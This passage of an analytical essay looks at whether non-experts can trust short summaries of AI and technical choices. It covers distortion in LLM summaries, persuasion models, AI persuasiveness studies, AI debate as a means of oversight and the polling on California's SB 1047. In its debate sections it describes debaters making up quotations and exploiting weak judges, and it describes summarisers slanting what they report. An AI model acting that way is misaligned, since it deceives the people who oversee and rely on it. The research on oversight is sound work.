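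In the most elaborate method, two models each wrote a summary with context. An AI agent then searched the source for the points on which the summaries disagreed and picked the summary that exaggerated less. Lee and colleagues did not let the agent edit the summaries, because its edits in early trials tended to remove the context. The flip rate on filings fell from 21.2 to 19.5 per cent, but this drop could easily be due to chance. When the judges chose among five labels instead of three, the simpler summaries with context did slightly better on filings than the ones the agent picked. The evidence therefore supports better instructions more clearly than extra checking.

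The study's main limitation is that the judges were language models, not people. They were also small, cheap models, as were the two that wrote the summaries in the table. A human investor might distrust a phrase like "the main new upside" and look for the original, or might be swayed by it even more easily.

A flip can also correct a mistake. Lee and colleagues tried their method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Forecasts based on the checked summaries correlated with actual returns 8.3 per cent more strongly than forecasts based on the full documents, and 23.8 per cent more strongly than those based on plain summaries. The researchers give only these relative changes, so it is hard to know how much to rely on them. But if a summary can lead to better forecasts than its source, some flips must correct errors that the judge made when it read the whole document.

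### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Models also drop qualifications when they summarise science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, producing 4,900 summaries. They checked whether the summaries broadened a conclusion by turning a result about particular participants into a claim about a whole category (such as "parental warmth is protective"), changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

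Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The table shows how many percentage points higher that share was in the summaries by some of the newer models.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

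Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they have not tested this. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is, to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

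People who write about science exaggerate too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts. For each of the 100 full articles, they had a summary from NEJM Journal Watch, in which specialists summarise research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a summary by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o or DeepSeek contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human summary. If, for example, 40 per cent of the human summaries had contained one, about 76 per cent of the models' summaries would have, which is slightly less than twice as many.

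None of these figures is a flip rate, because nobody in the study had to make a choice. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" would rarely alter a decision, but other changes could. One trial found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. That wording might not change the choice of a family that cares only about blood sugar, but it could lead a family that also hopes for weight loss to choose wrongly.

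How misleading a broad statement is also depends on how people interpret it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpret unquantified claims differently. So a model may broaden a conclusion because it interprets the original as claiming more than the scientists intended.

The newest models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from early 2025, and later models could give quite different results. Researchers are still designing tests for the problem. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes instructions for writing financial texts full of narrow claims, such as a 12 per cent rise in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in one region during one quarter. A summariser fails if it reports the rise as though it applied everywhere.

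### Altered reviews and purchases

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested whether summaries written by language models change what people choose. The models summarised product reviews and news interviews, and the summary's overall tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the source's in 26.42 per cent of cases. The researchers then picked examples in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, and asked people whether they would buy the product. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people took part. Those who read the summaries said they would buy in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the original reviews.

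This is good evidence that a distorted summary can change what people choose. The published abstract describes buyers as "32% more likely" to purchase, but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent. The summaries also raised the price people would pay, though by only 4.5 per cent.

However, the experiment used the worst cases. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, only about 4 per cent of the summaries of Amazon reviews changed from neutral or negative to positive. If those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, purchases overall would rise by only about 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might put buyers off, but the experiment did not test such cases. Alessa and colleagues told a reviewer that it "remains unknown" how often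 people's behaviour would change. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries are systematically more positive than the reviews they summarise, so the usual direction of the change may vary.

The rate at which summaries change the tone is also uncertain. Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify the texts, and its labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92 per cent of the time. If it mislabelled 8 per cent of sources and, independently, 8 per cent of summaries, about 15 per cent of pairs would seem to differ in tone even if none did. That is close to the rate the earlier version found for three of its four models on Amazon reviews. Errors on a review and its own summary are probably not independent, so the true effect of mislabelling should be smaller. Human labels for a sample of the pairs would settle this. A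 test like Lee and colleagues' rereading of the source would not, because a classifier can make the same mistake every time.

### Choosing sentences by their effect on a decision

If ordinary summaries lose the information a decision depends on, a summariser could look for that information directly. Hsu and Tan (2021) developed DecSum, an early method for doing this, in *Decision-Focused Summarization*. They tested it by using the text of a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews to predict its average rating after 50 reviews.

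They began by training a model, *f*, to predict the later rating from all ten reviews. DecSum then built a summary one sentence at a time, looking for a set of sentences *S* from the full text *X* that made this quantity as small as possible:

$$\alpha\log|f(S)-f(X)|+\beta\log W(S,X)+\gamma R(S)$$

The first term is small if the selected sentences lead the model to the same prediction as the full text. But if half the reviewers loved a restaurant and half hated it, the single sentence "It was fine" might lead to the right prediction while hiding the disagreement. *W* therefore measures how much the spread of the model's predictions for individual sentences in the summary differs from the spread for all the sentences. *R* penalises repetition, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights.

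With the full text, the model's typical error was about 0.37 stars. The error was almost the same with DecSum's sentences but rose to about 0.69 with sentences from PreSumm, a standard summariser. PreSumm did no better than randomly chosen sentences. Hsu and Tan also showed people short summaries for pairs of restaurants with equal ratings so far, and asked which would do better later. Only DecSum's summaries helped people beat chance. They were less coherent and grammatical than ordinary summaries, so an editor judging the prose would probably have preferred the ordinary ones, which were less useful.

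Later work has moved away from training a separate model for each decision. Lee and colleagues described the decision in their instructions to the model, which anyone can do for a new choice. They also cite two studies from 2025. Trienes and colleagues found that the content that language models prioritise in a text matches human judgements of importance only weakly. Kuwahara and colleagues developed summaries with statistical guarantees about how much of the critical content they include, though someone still has to decide what is critical.

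DecSum is also partly circular, because it needs a model that already decides well from the full text. If the chooser had such a model, she could use its one-word decision instead of a summary. She might still want a summary because she has information or values that the model lacks, but the sentences that best reproduce the model's decision may not be the ones that help her improve on it.

A bad model makes this worse. Suppose *f* puts the risk of a new AI system at 0.05 when the engineers' evidence supports 0.30. DecSum would then pick sentences that make 0.05 look right. The flip rate, measured against the model's own decisions, would be zero, even though the board would lose 8 by releasing the system. Somebody who wanted the board to release it could also use the same procedure to slant a summary on purpose.

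Hsu and Tan could limit this danger because they knew how the ratings of 18,112 restaurants had turned out. Without such a record, researchers need another standard for a good decision. Lee and colleagues used a model's decision from the full source as their standard, which avoids training a new model but still assumes that the model making the decision understands the source.

### Flip rates for people

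A better test would compare the decisions of human non-experts with those of experts. Several experts would read each full document and independently decide what a person with stated values should do. Researchers would then randomly assign non-experts with those values to read a model's plain summary, a summary written for the decision, an expert's summary, or only the document's title. The title group would show how often people choose correctly without a summary.

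The experts would also disagree with one another, and the researchers could use their rate of disagreement as a baseline. If two experts reach different decisions on 15 per cent of the documents, and readers of the summaries also differ from an expert on 15 per cent, the summaries do about as well as a second expert would. The researchers should choose a subject on which experts have a good record, such as common medical treatments. Next-quarter share returns would be a poor choice, because even an expert who has read everything may predict them badly. The researchers should also estimate how much each changed decision would harm the chooser.

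Such a trial could be fairly small if people respond to summaries as the models did. It would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in flips from 30 to 20 per cent. Detecting the difference between 21.2 and 19.5 per cent would take almost 9,000 in each group, so it makes sense to test first whether naming the decision and asking for context helps human readers at all.

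## Can a chooser rely on a summary from an interested party?

Unlike the language models in those studies, people who brief a chooser often stand to gain from distorting a document. Engineers may want a larger testing budget, and a product team may earn a bonus if the board approves a release. They can easily slant a summary, because shortening a long report means leaving out most of it, and readers can't see what is missing. Economists have two well-known models of advice from an interested party. In one, the chooser can't check anything the expert says, and in the other, everything the expert says is true.

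### Advice that nobody can check

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the first model of *cheap talk* in 1982. Cheap talk is messages that take the sender no money or effort to send and that the receiver can't verify.

Suppose the board must decide how much to spend on testing. The right amount for the company is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million, and only the engineers know what it is. The board's loss is the square of the gap between what it spends and the right amount. The engineers' loss is also the square of a gap, but they would like the board to spend $50,000 more than the right amount. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare writes the two utilities as

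$$u_R=-(\theta-a)^2,\qquad u_S=-(\theta+b-a)^2$$

where *u<sub>R</sub>* is the receiver's utility, *u<sub>S</sub>* is the sender's, *θ* is the right amount, *a* is what the board spends and *b* is the sender's bias. In millions of dollars, the bias here is 1/20.

The engineers can't credibly name an exact figure. If the board believed their figure, they would add $50,000 to it. If the board subtracted $50,000 to correct for this, they would add $100,000, and so on. But they can credibly use a few broad categories, because they could then exaggerate only by moving up a whole category, which might lead the board to spend more than even the engineers want.

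Suppose the engineers say only which interval contains the right amount, and the board spends the amount in the middle of that interval. If the right amount lies exactly on the border between two intervals, the engineers must like the two middle amounts equally. Otherwise they would lie whenever the right amount was close to the border. This condition makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *x*, then *N* intervals fill the range from 0 to 1 when

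$$Nx+2N(N-1)b=1$$

Since *x* must be greater than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. With a bias of 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the engineers can name at most three. "Low" covers amounts up to about $133,000, "medium" covers amounts from there to about $467,000, and "high" covers anything above that. The board's typical error (the square root of its average loss) falls from $289,000 without advice to $126,000 with it.

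The engineers could name seven intervals if their bias were $10,000, but could tell the board nothing it should believe if their bias were $250,000. The board needs only one number in both cases, so how much an expert can pass on depends on shared interests as well as on how simple the subject is. Even three intervals is a maximum, because Crawford and Sobel's theorem, as stated in lecture slides from Columbia University, also allows any smaller number, including a single interval that conveys nothing.

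The board could instead let the engineers set the budget. They would then overspend by $50,000 every time, which is less than half the typical error with three categories. Someone who knows that an expert's bias is small may therefore do better to follow the expert's recommendation than to ask for information and discount it. But the model assumes that the board knows the size of the bias, and real boards often don't.

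### Steering with true statements

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully to a judge. Before the investigation, both believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she is willing to convict if the chance of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor gets 1 for any conviction.

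Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that, among 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as not, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and knows exactly how the investigation works.

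The investigation helps the prosecutor but doesn't help her at all. She would be right in 70 of 100 cases if she acquitted everyone. With the investigation, she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70 cases.

A product team could do the same to the board. Suppose the board puts the risk of harm at 0.3 and so would hold a system without further evidence. The team chooses a test that passes every safe system and 7 in 15 harmful ones. A pass lowers the risk to one-sixth, at which releasing is as good as holding. A slightly stricter test would make the board prefer to release. The board then releases 84 per cent of systems and expects a utility of 0, the same as if it released nothing. With a perfect test, it would release 70 per cent and expect 7.

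Every test result the team reports is true. The estimates the board might reach after seeing a result must average out to its original estimate, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that Bayes's law puts no other limit on them, so the team can choose how far apart they are.

This board at least knows how weak the test is. If it wrongly believed the test was perfect, the team could use a test that every system passes, and the board would release them all and lose 8 on average.

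Making the message shorter doesn't remove the problem. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, describe a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 from a bad one, so they approve a project only if the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. If the firm can send a message about every project, it can use the prosecutor's method to get 4/7 of them approved.

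Now suppose the firm has only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it talks about half the projects and ignores the rest, it gets 2/7 of all projects approved. It can do better by recommending a pair of projects whenever both are good, and one time in six when only one is. Each project in a recommended pair then has a 7/8 chance of being good, and the investors approve a third of all projects. With many projects, the firm can link all its messages and get close to 51.9 per cent approved. This is still more than the half that are good, and the investors still gain nothing on average.

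The limit harms honest advice more than self-interested advice. By the same kind of calculation, an honest firm could earn its investors 0.5 per project without the limit but at most about 0.35 with it, a loss of about 30 per cent. The self-interested firm loses only about 9 per cent of its approvals.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Real readers don't reason perfectly, as the readers in these models do, and AI systems have become very good at persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The discussion usually lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner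 was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated.

The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

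| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who opposed a proposal at first, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

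The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from giving more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

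These results don't show how far an ordinary summariser slants its readers' choices, because the systems were holding conversations, not writing summaries, and the researchers had told them to persuade. But a company could give its summariser the same instruction, and the results suggest that many readers wouldn't notice. A strict word limit would help real readers more than perfectly rational ones, because the summariser couldn't make as many claims. The summary still wouldn't be safe, since the restricted systems shifted opinion about as much as the coached debaters, who shifted it by 9.7 points.

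The effects faded. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading would do little to protect a board that votes the same afternoon it reads the summary.

A summariser that knows the chooser's values can write a more useful summary, but it could also use that knowledge to slant the summary more effectively. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), one study found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, but another found that tailoring made little difference and that factual detail mattered much more.

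### Why two interested parties may be better than one

A chooser who can't trust one interested party could hear from two who want opposite things. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than people. In *debate*, two equally capable systems argue for different answers and a judge, who may know much less, picks the winner. The researchers assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, arguing honestly should be the best way to win.

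Debate could also let a judge assess a very long argument through a short exchange. Suppose the case for releasing the system has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is wrong. The product team splits the argument into two halves and states what each half establishes. A critic who has found a mistake says which half it is in. The team splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one step is left. The judge needs to check only that step, because the critic loses the debate if it is correct. As in the INDEX problem, someone who knows where to look can save the chooser nearly all the reading.

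This fails if the critic can't find the mistake. The team could produce an argument with 1,000 plausible steps without knowing which one is wrong. The critic might have good evidence that the conclusion is false, but if he guessed which step was wrong, he would be right only one time in 1,000. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and have designed more complicated forms of debate to reduce it.

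Debate also fails if the judge can't assess the last step. If the dispute comes down to whether a statistical method suits the data, a director who doesn't know statistics is no better off than when the debate began. Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's predictable weaknesses. And if neither side knows about a danger, or both would rather not mention it, the judge won't hear about it.

### Experiments with human judges

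The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds with a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and asked them to choose between two answers to a hard question about it. Written arguments for both answers didn't make them more accurate, but short extracts from the story did. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of rebuttals. Judges who saw only the extracts and the story were right 74.8 per cent of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

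In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges only the arguments about a story and whatever short passages the debaters chose to quote from it. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent in *consultancy*, where they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the two methods did equally well.

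By the next year, better models and prompts had changed that. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and each transcript limited to 900 words. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, close to the 89 per cent other researchers had found for people who could read the whole story.

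| Percentage of correct answers | No arguments | One advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 74.8 | not tested | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues also selected more persuasive arguments and showed them to language models acting as judges. The judges became less accurate when a lone advocate was more persuasive, but more accurate when opposing debaters were, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more. If this holds for people, the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is dangerous mainly when the chooser hears only one side.

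More recent experiments have used real-world topics and produced smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a topic many already had firm views on. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single advocate reduced it by 1.3 per cent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) selected ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a separate group who heard only one advocate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

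The rise after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is not much better than tossing a coin. Judging by the percentages, only about 90 people took part in the debate condition, so the true figure could be anywhere from 47 to 68 per cent. The debate group also started about ten points below the other group, and the gap between the two groups afterwards could easily be due to chance. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the combined answers were right 65.3 per cent of the time after debate, up from 45.8 per cent before.

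The board can work out how accurate a debate has to be to help it decide. Suppose it puts the risk of harm at 0.3, and a debate leads it to the right answer equally often whether the system is safe or harmful. A debate that is 88 per cent accurate is then worth 4.4 out of a possible 7, and a single advocate with 78 per cent accuracy is worth 2.2. Below about 68 per cent, the board should hold the system back regardless of what it hears, so a debate that is 57.6 per cent accurate is worth nothing.

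Debate has had mixed results when language models are the judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's. These judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debaters had little to tell them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges that could see both a programming or logic problem and a proposed answer. A critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended just to repeat the critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but plausibly an objection helps only if the critic knows something the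 judge doesn't and the judge checks the objection.

A debater can also win by cheating. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested debate as a way to train models on another model's judgements. Extra rounds helped more when the judge was weaker. But one debater routinely made up quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

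### Simpler checks on a summary

Much of debate's benefit may come without back-and-forth. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well, so a single independent critique was enough. A board could ask for the product team's summary and then for a one-page critique from someone who would gain by finding a fault in it.

Choosers seem to judge better when the writers expect opposition. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a test in which judges read a case for each answer, and neither writer could reply to the other. Judges were more accurate when the models had trained to beat an opponent than when they had trained to argue alone, though the format was the same. A writer who expects a rival has less reason to rely on a claim that the rival's case will discredit. A board that asks for two summaries should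 therefore tell each writer about the other.

Spot checks against the source take little effort, and the first experiments supported them, since extracts from the story helped more than arguments about it. Khan and colleagues automated part of the checking with a tool that marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text, which would catch a debater who invents quotations.

Random checks work less well. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims and the chooser looks up five. If one claim is false, she has a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and if three are false, a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one. Omissions are much harder to find. If the crucial warning is on one page of a 300-page report, reading ten random pages gives her a one in 30 chance of seeing it. A critic who has read the report can tell her which page to open, and she can then read it to see whether he is telling the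 truth, so the two checks work best together.

Liability for omissions is aimed at the same gap. Doctors already face it under the law of informed consent. Liability deters someone only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what he gains. If the product team gains 10 from a release, and one omission in five comes to light, the penalty must be above 50.

People who fear being sued may include everything, which would produce Fischhoff's "core dump" again. A rule that covers only decision-relevant omissions would reduce this, but a court would then need experts to tell it which facts were relevant. Liability also comes only after the harm. If an AI system writes the summary, the penalty has to fall on the people who built or deployed it. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend more on those people than on the audience.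 The case for liability rests on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments like those behind the case for critiques and extracts.

These checks might not stop the team from choosing a test that nearly half of harmful systems pass. The summary could then report the result accurately and include all the data without helping the board. The best protection is for the board, or somebody without a stake in the release, to choose the test before anyone sees the results. If the board also keeps a list of the tests it has ordered, it will notice when a result is missing and can treat that as bad news.

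### When the judge lacks the concepts

The largest gains from debate come from experiments with stories that the judges hadn't read but would have understood. A single quotation could therefore settle a dispute. Non-experts who have to choose often wouldn't understand the evidence even if they had all of it, just as a director could have all the engineers' test logs and still not know what they meant.

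Carro and colleagues used subjects that come closer to this, but the questions were mostly about facts a reader could understand once somebody stated them. The researchers acknowledge that no specialists had verified the statements and that the questions didn't require long chains of reasoning.

A better test would use a technical subject, such as cryptography or medical statistics, in which specialists agree on the answers. Half the questions would depend on a fact that anyone could understand from a quotation, and half on a concept that usually takes weeks to learn. Researchers would randomly assign non-experts to read one advocate's summary, that summary plus a critique, or a full debate, and give all of them access to the source. In some debates, the honest side would know that the other side's conclusion was wrong but not which step was mistaken. These debates would test how much harm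 obfuscated arguments do.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, the researchers would need about 355 independent judgements in each group for each kind of question. If debate helped only with the factual questions, a chooser could use it to reveal evidence that one side had left out, but would still need to trust somebody on the technical points. If it helped as much with the conceptual questions, non-experts could settle some technical disputes without learning the subject first. The researchers should also compare the accuracy they measure with the accuracy a real decision requires, which for the board would be at least 68 per cent.

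## Which technical AI choices can be put to non-experts in brief?

The four views suggest four questions to ask about a choice before anyone tries to summarise what experts know about it.

1. Is there a short list of options that will stay the same? If so, the advice can be as short as the name of one option. People who are still working out their options need to know how things work.
2. Does the expert know the chooser's values, or can the expert ask? If not, the summary should give probabilities rather than a recommendation.
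3. Do a few facts settle the choice, each on its own? If the facts matter only in combination, the expert has to combine them and report the result.
4. Can somebody check the summary? If not, the chooser needs some other reason to trust whoever wrote it.

The choice between two heartburn drugs passes on every question, and a one-page box more than doubled the share of people who picked the better drug. The choice of mutual funds fails on the third question, because which shares were cheapest depended on both the charges and when the investor sold.

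### A vote on a technical bill

By September 2024, California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047, a safety bill for the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom had only two options, to sign it or veto it.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the bill covered only developers who spent over $100 million on the computing power to train a model, or over $10 million on altering one. They would have to take reasonable care in writing and following a safety plan, pay for an outside audit every year, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. After the final amendments, the state's attorney general could sue only once a catastrophe was imminent or had happened. A voter can understand all this without knowing how a language model works, and can check it against the text of the bill.

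Pollsters described the bill to voters in a few sentences, but the results depended heavily on who wrote the description. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber did not at first publish the full results. Just before the question about the bill, respondents read an estimate that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs. In the question itself, they read that a new state agency would decide how companies could develop AI models, that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave the state (Rosenblatt 2024, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*). The question included no argument for the bill.

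The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation of AI, ran several polls of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* gives the questions from July. People read that the bill would require companies to run safety tests and make them liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. They then read arguments from both sides, but one point against the bill, that its supporters were "fear mongering", was more an insult than a reason to oppose it.

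In September, AIPI wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the wording they agreed on. This wording replaced the weak arguments against the bill with a stronger one, that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies.

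| Poll (2024) | What people read about the bill | For (per cent) | Against (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests and liability, with arguments from both sides | 59 | 20 |
| Chamber of Commerce, August | A new agency and fines for startups, with arguments against only | 28 | 46 |
| AIPI and Ball, September | Safety plans, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62 | 25 |

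AIPI's *Poll* found 65 per cent for the bill and 25 per cent against. It ended four days before the Chamber's began, so changing opinions can't explain the Chamber's result. If the two groups of voters were otherwise alike, at least 37 people in every 100 would have supported the bill after one description but not after the other. Some of this gap may come from the answer options, because 26 per cent of the Chamber's respondents chose "neutral". A spokeswoman told the *Prospect* that the Chamber's question came from the bill's language about penalties, but its description was wrong about who would have to comply, because very few startups could spend $100 million on training a model.

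Supporters of the bill also paid for polls. The *Prospect* reports 77 per cent support in a poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, and 70 per cent in AIPI's poll from late August. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, gives the highest figure, although that poll was of voters nationwide.

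The joint poll provides the best evidence of any poll in the group because each side could reject wording that favoured the other. Its result was close to AIPI's earlier ones, so the majority for the bill did not depend on descriptions that only supporters would accept. The poll doesn't show that well-informed voters would have supported the bill, because respondents read only a paragraph.

Their support also weakened as the poll went on. When the pollsters asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, 54 per cent chose the supporters and 28 per cent the opponents. The split narrowed to 48 to 33 when they heard that the supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the opponents included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. These were different questions in a fixed order, so the poll can't show what caused the decline, but opinion was not settled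 if the lead could fall from 37 points to 15 within one questionnaire. In the July poll, 59 per cent supported the bill, but only 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it and 38 per cent were unsure.

The agreed wording also had gaps. It mentioned lawsuits "for violations", though by then the attorney general could not sue until harm was imminent. None of the three descriptions in the table included the $100 million threshold, which could have decided the choice of a voter worried mainly about startups. Two opponents can agree on wording that is fair to both and still leave out a fact that would change some voters' choices. A pollster could measure how much the threshold mattered by adding it to the question for a randomly chosen half of respondents. Detecting a five-point change in support would take about 1,500 people in each half.

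Even legislators, who had the bill's text, may have acted on bad summaries of it. An earlier version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety and stated that this did not mean certainty. But critics said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. According to Brookings, this mistake probably helped get the standard removed. Anyone could have checked the claim, but that helps a chooser only if somebody does check and the correction reaches her.

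A short description can therefore cover the bill's contents, but not what the bill would have done if Newsom hadn't vetoed it on 29 September. Judging whether it would have prevented a catastrophe or driven companies out of California takes a forecast, so a voter needs an expert's probability or a trusted endorsement.

### Longer briefings for the public

Some organisers have tried giving people more than a paragraph. In October 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national discussion of Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms used in decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with briefing materials. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. This measures the effect of a briefing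 much better than a poll does, because both groups see the same news. But comparing the groups' final answers can establish only large effects. If about half of people favoured a proposal, the national groups would have to differ by about 9 percentage points, and the Colorado groups by about 18, to rule out chance.

Other events let people write their own proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland who met for four days in November 2025 and spent the first day mainly learning about AI. They produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. A yes-or-no poll can't produce new options like these. But of the 7,000 people invited to fill in a questionnaire, only 734 did, and only 177 of those were willing to attend. The organisers then used a weighted lottery to make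 the final group more representative. This reduced the share of graduates, but a lottery can't correct for whatever made someone want to spend two weekends discussing AI.

Some evidence suggests that discussion changes opinions. At an earlier forum on chatbots, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together in their views. Participants rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher, but that rating, like the regret questionnaires in trials of decision aids, measures how people felt rather than how well they chose. Agreement doesn't prove that they chose better either, since everyone at an event reads the same briefing and may pick up the same mistake from it. To test the briefing, the organisers would have to give some participants a different one, written by another team of experts.

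### Releasing a model on its headline numbers

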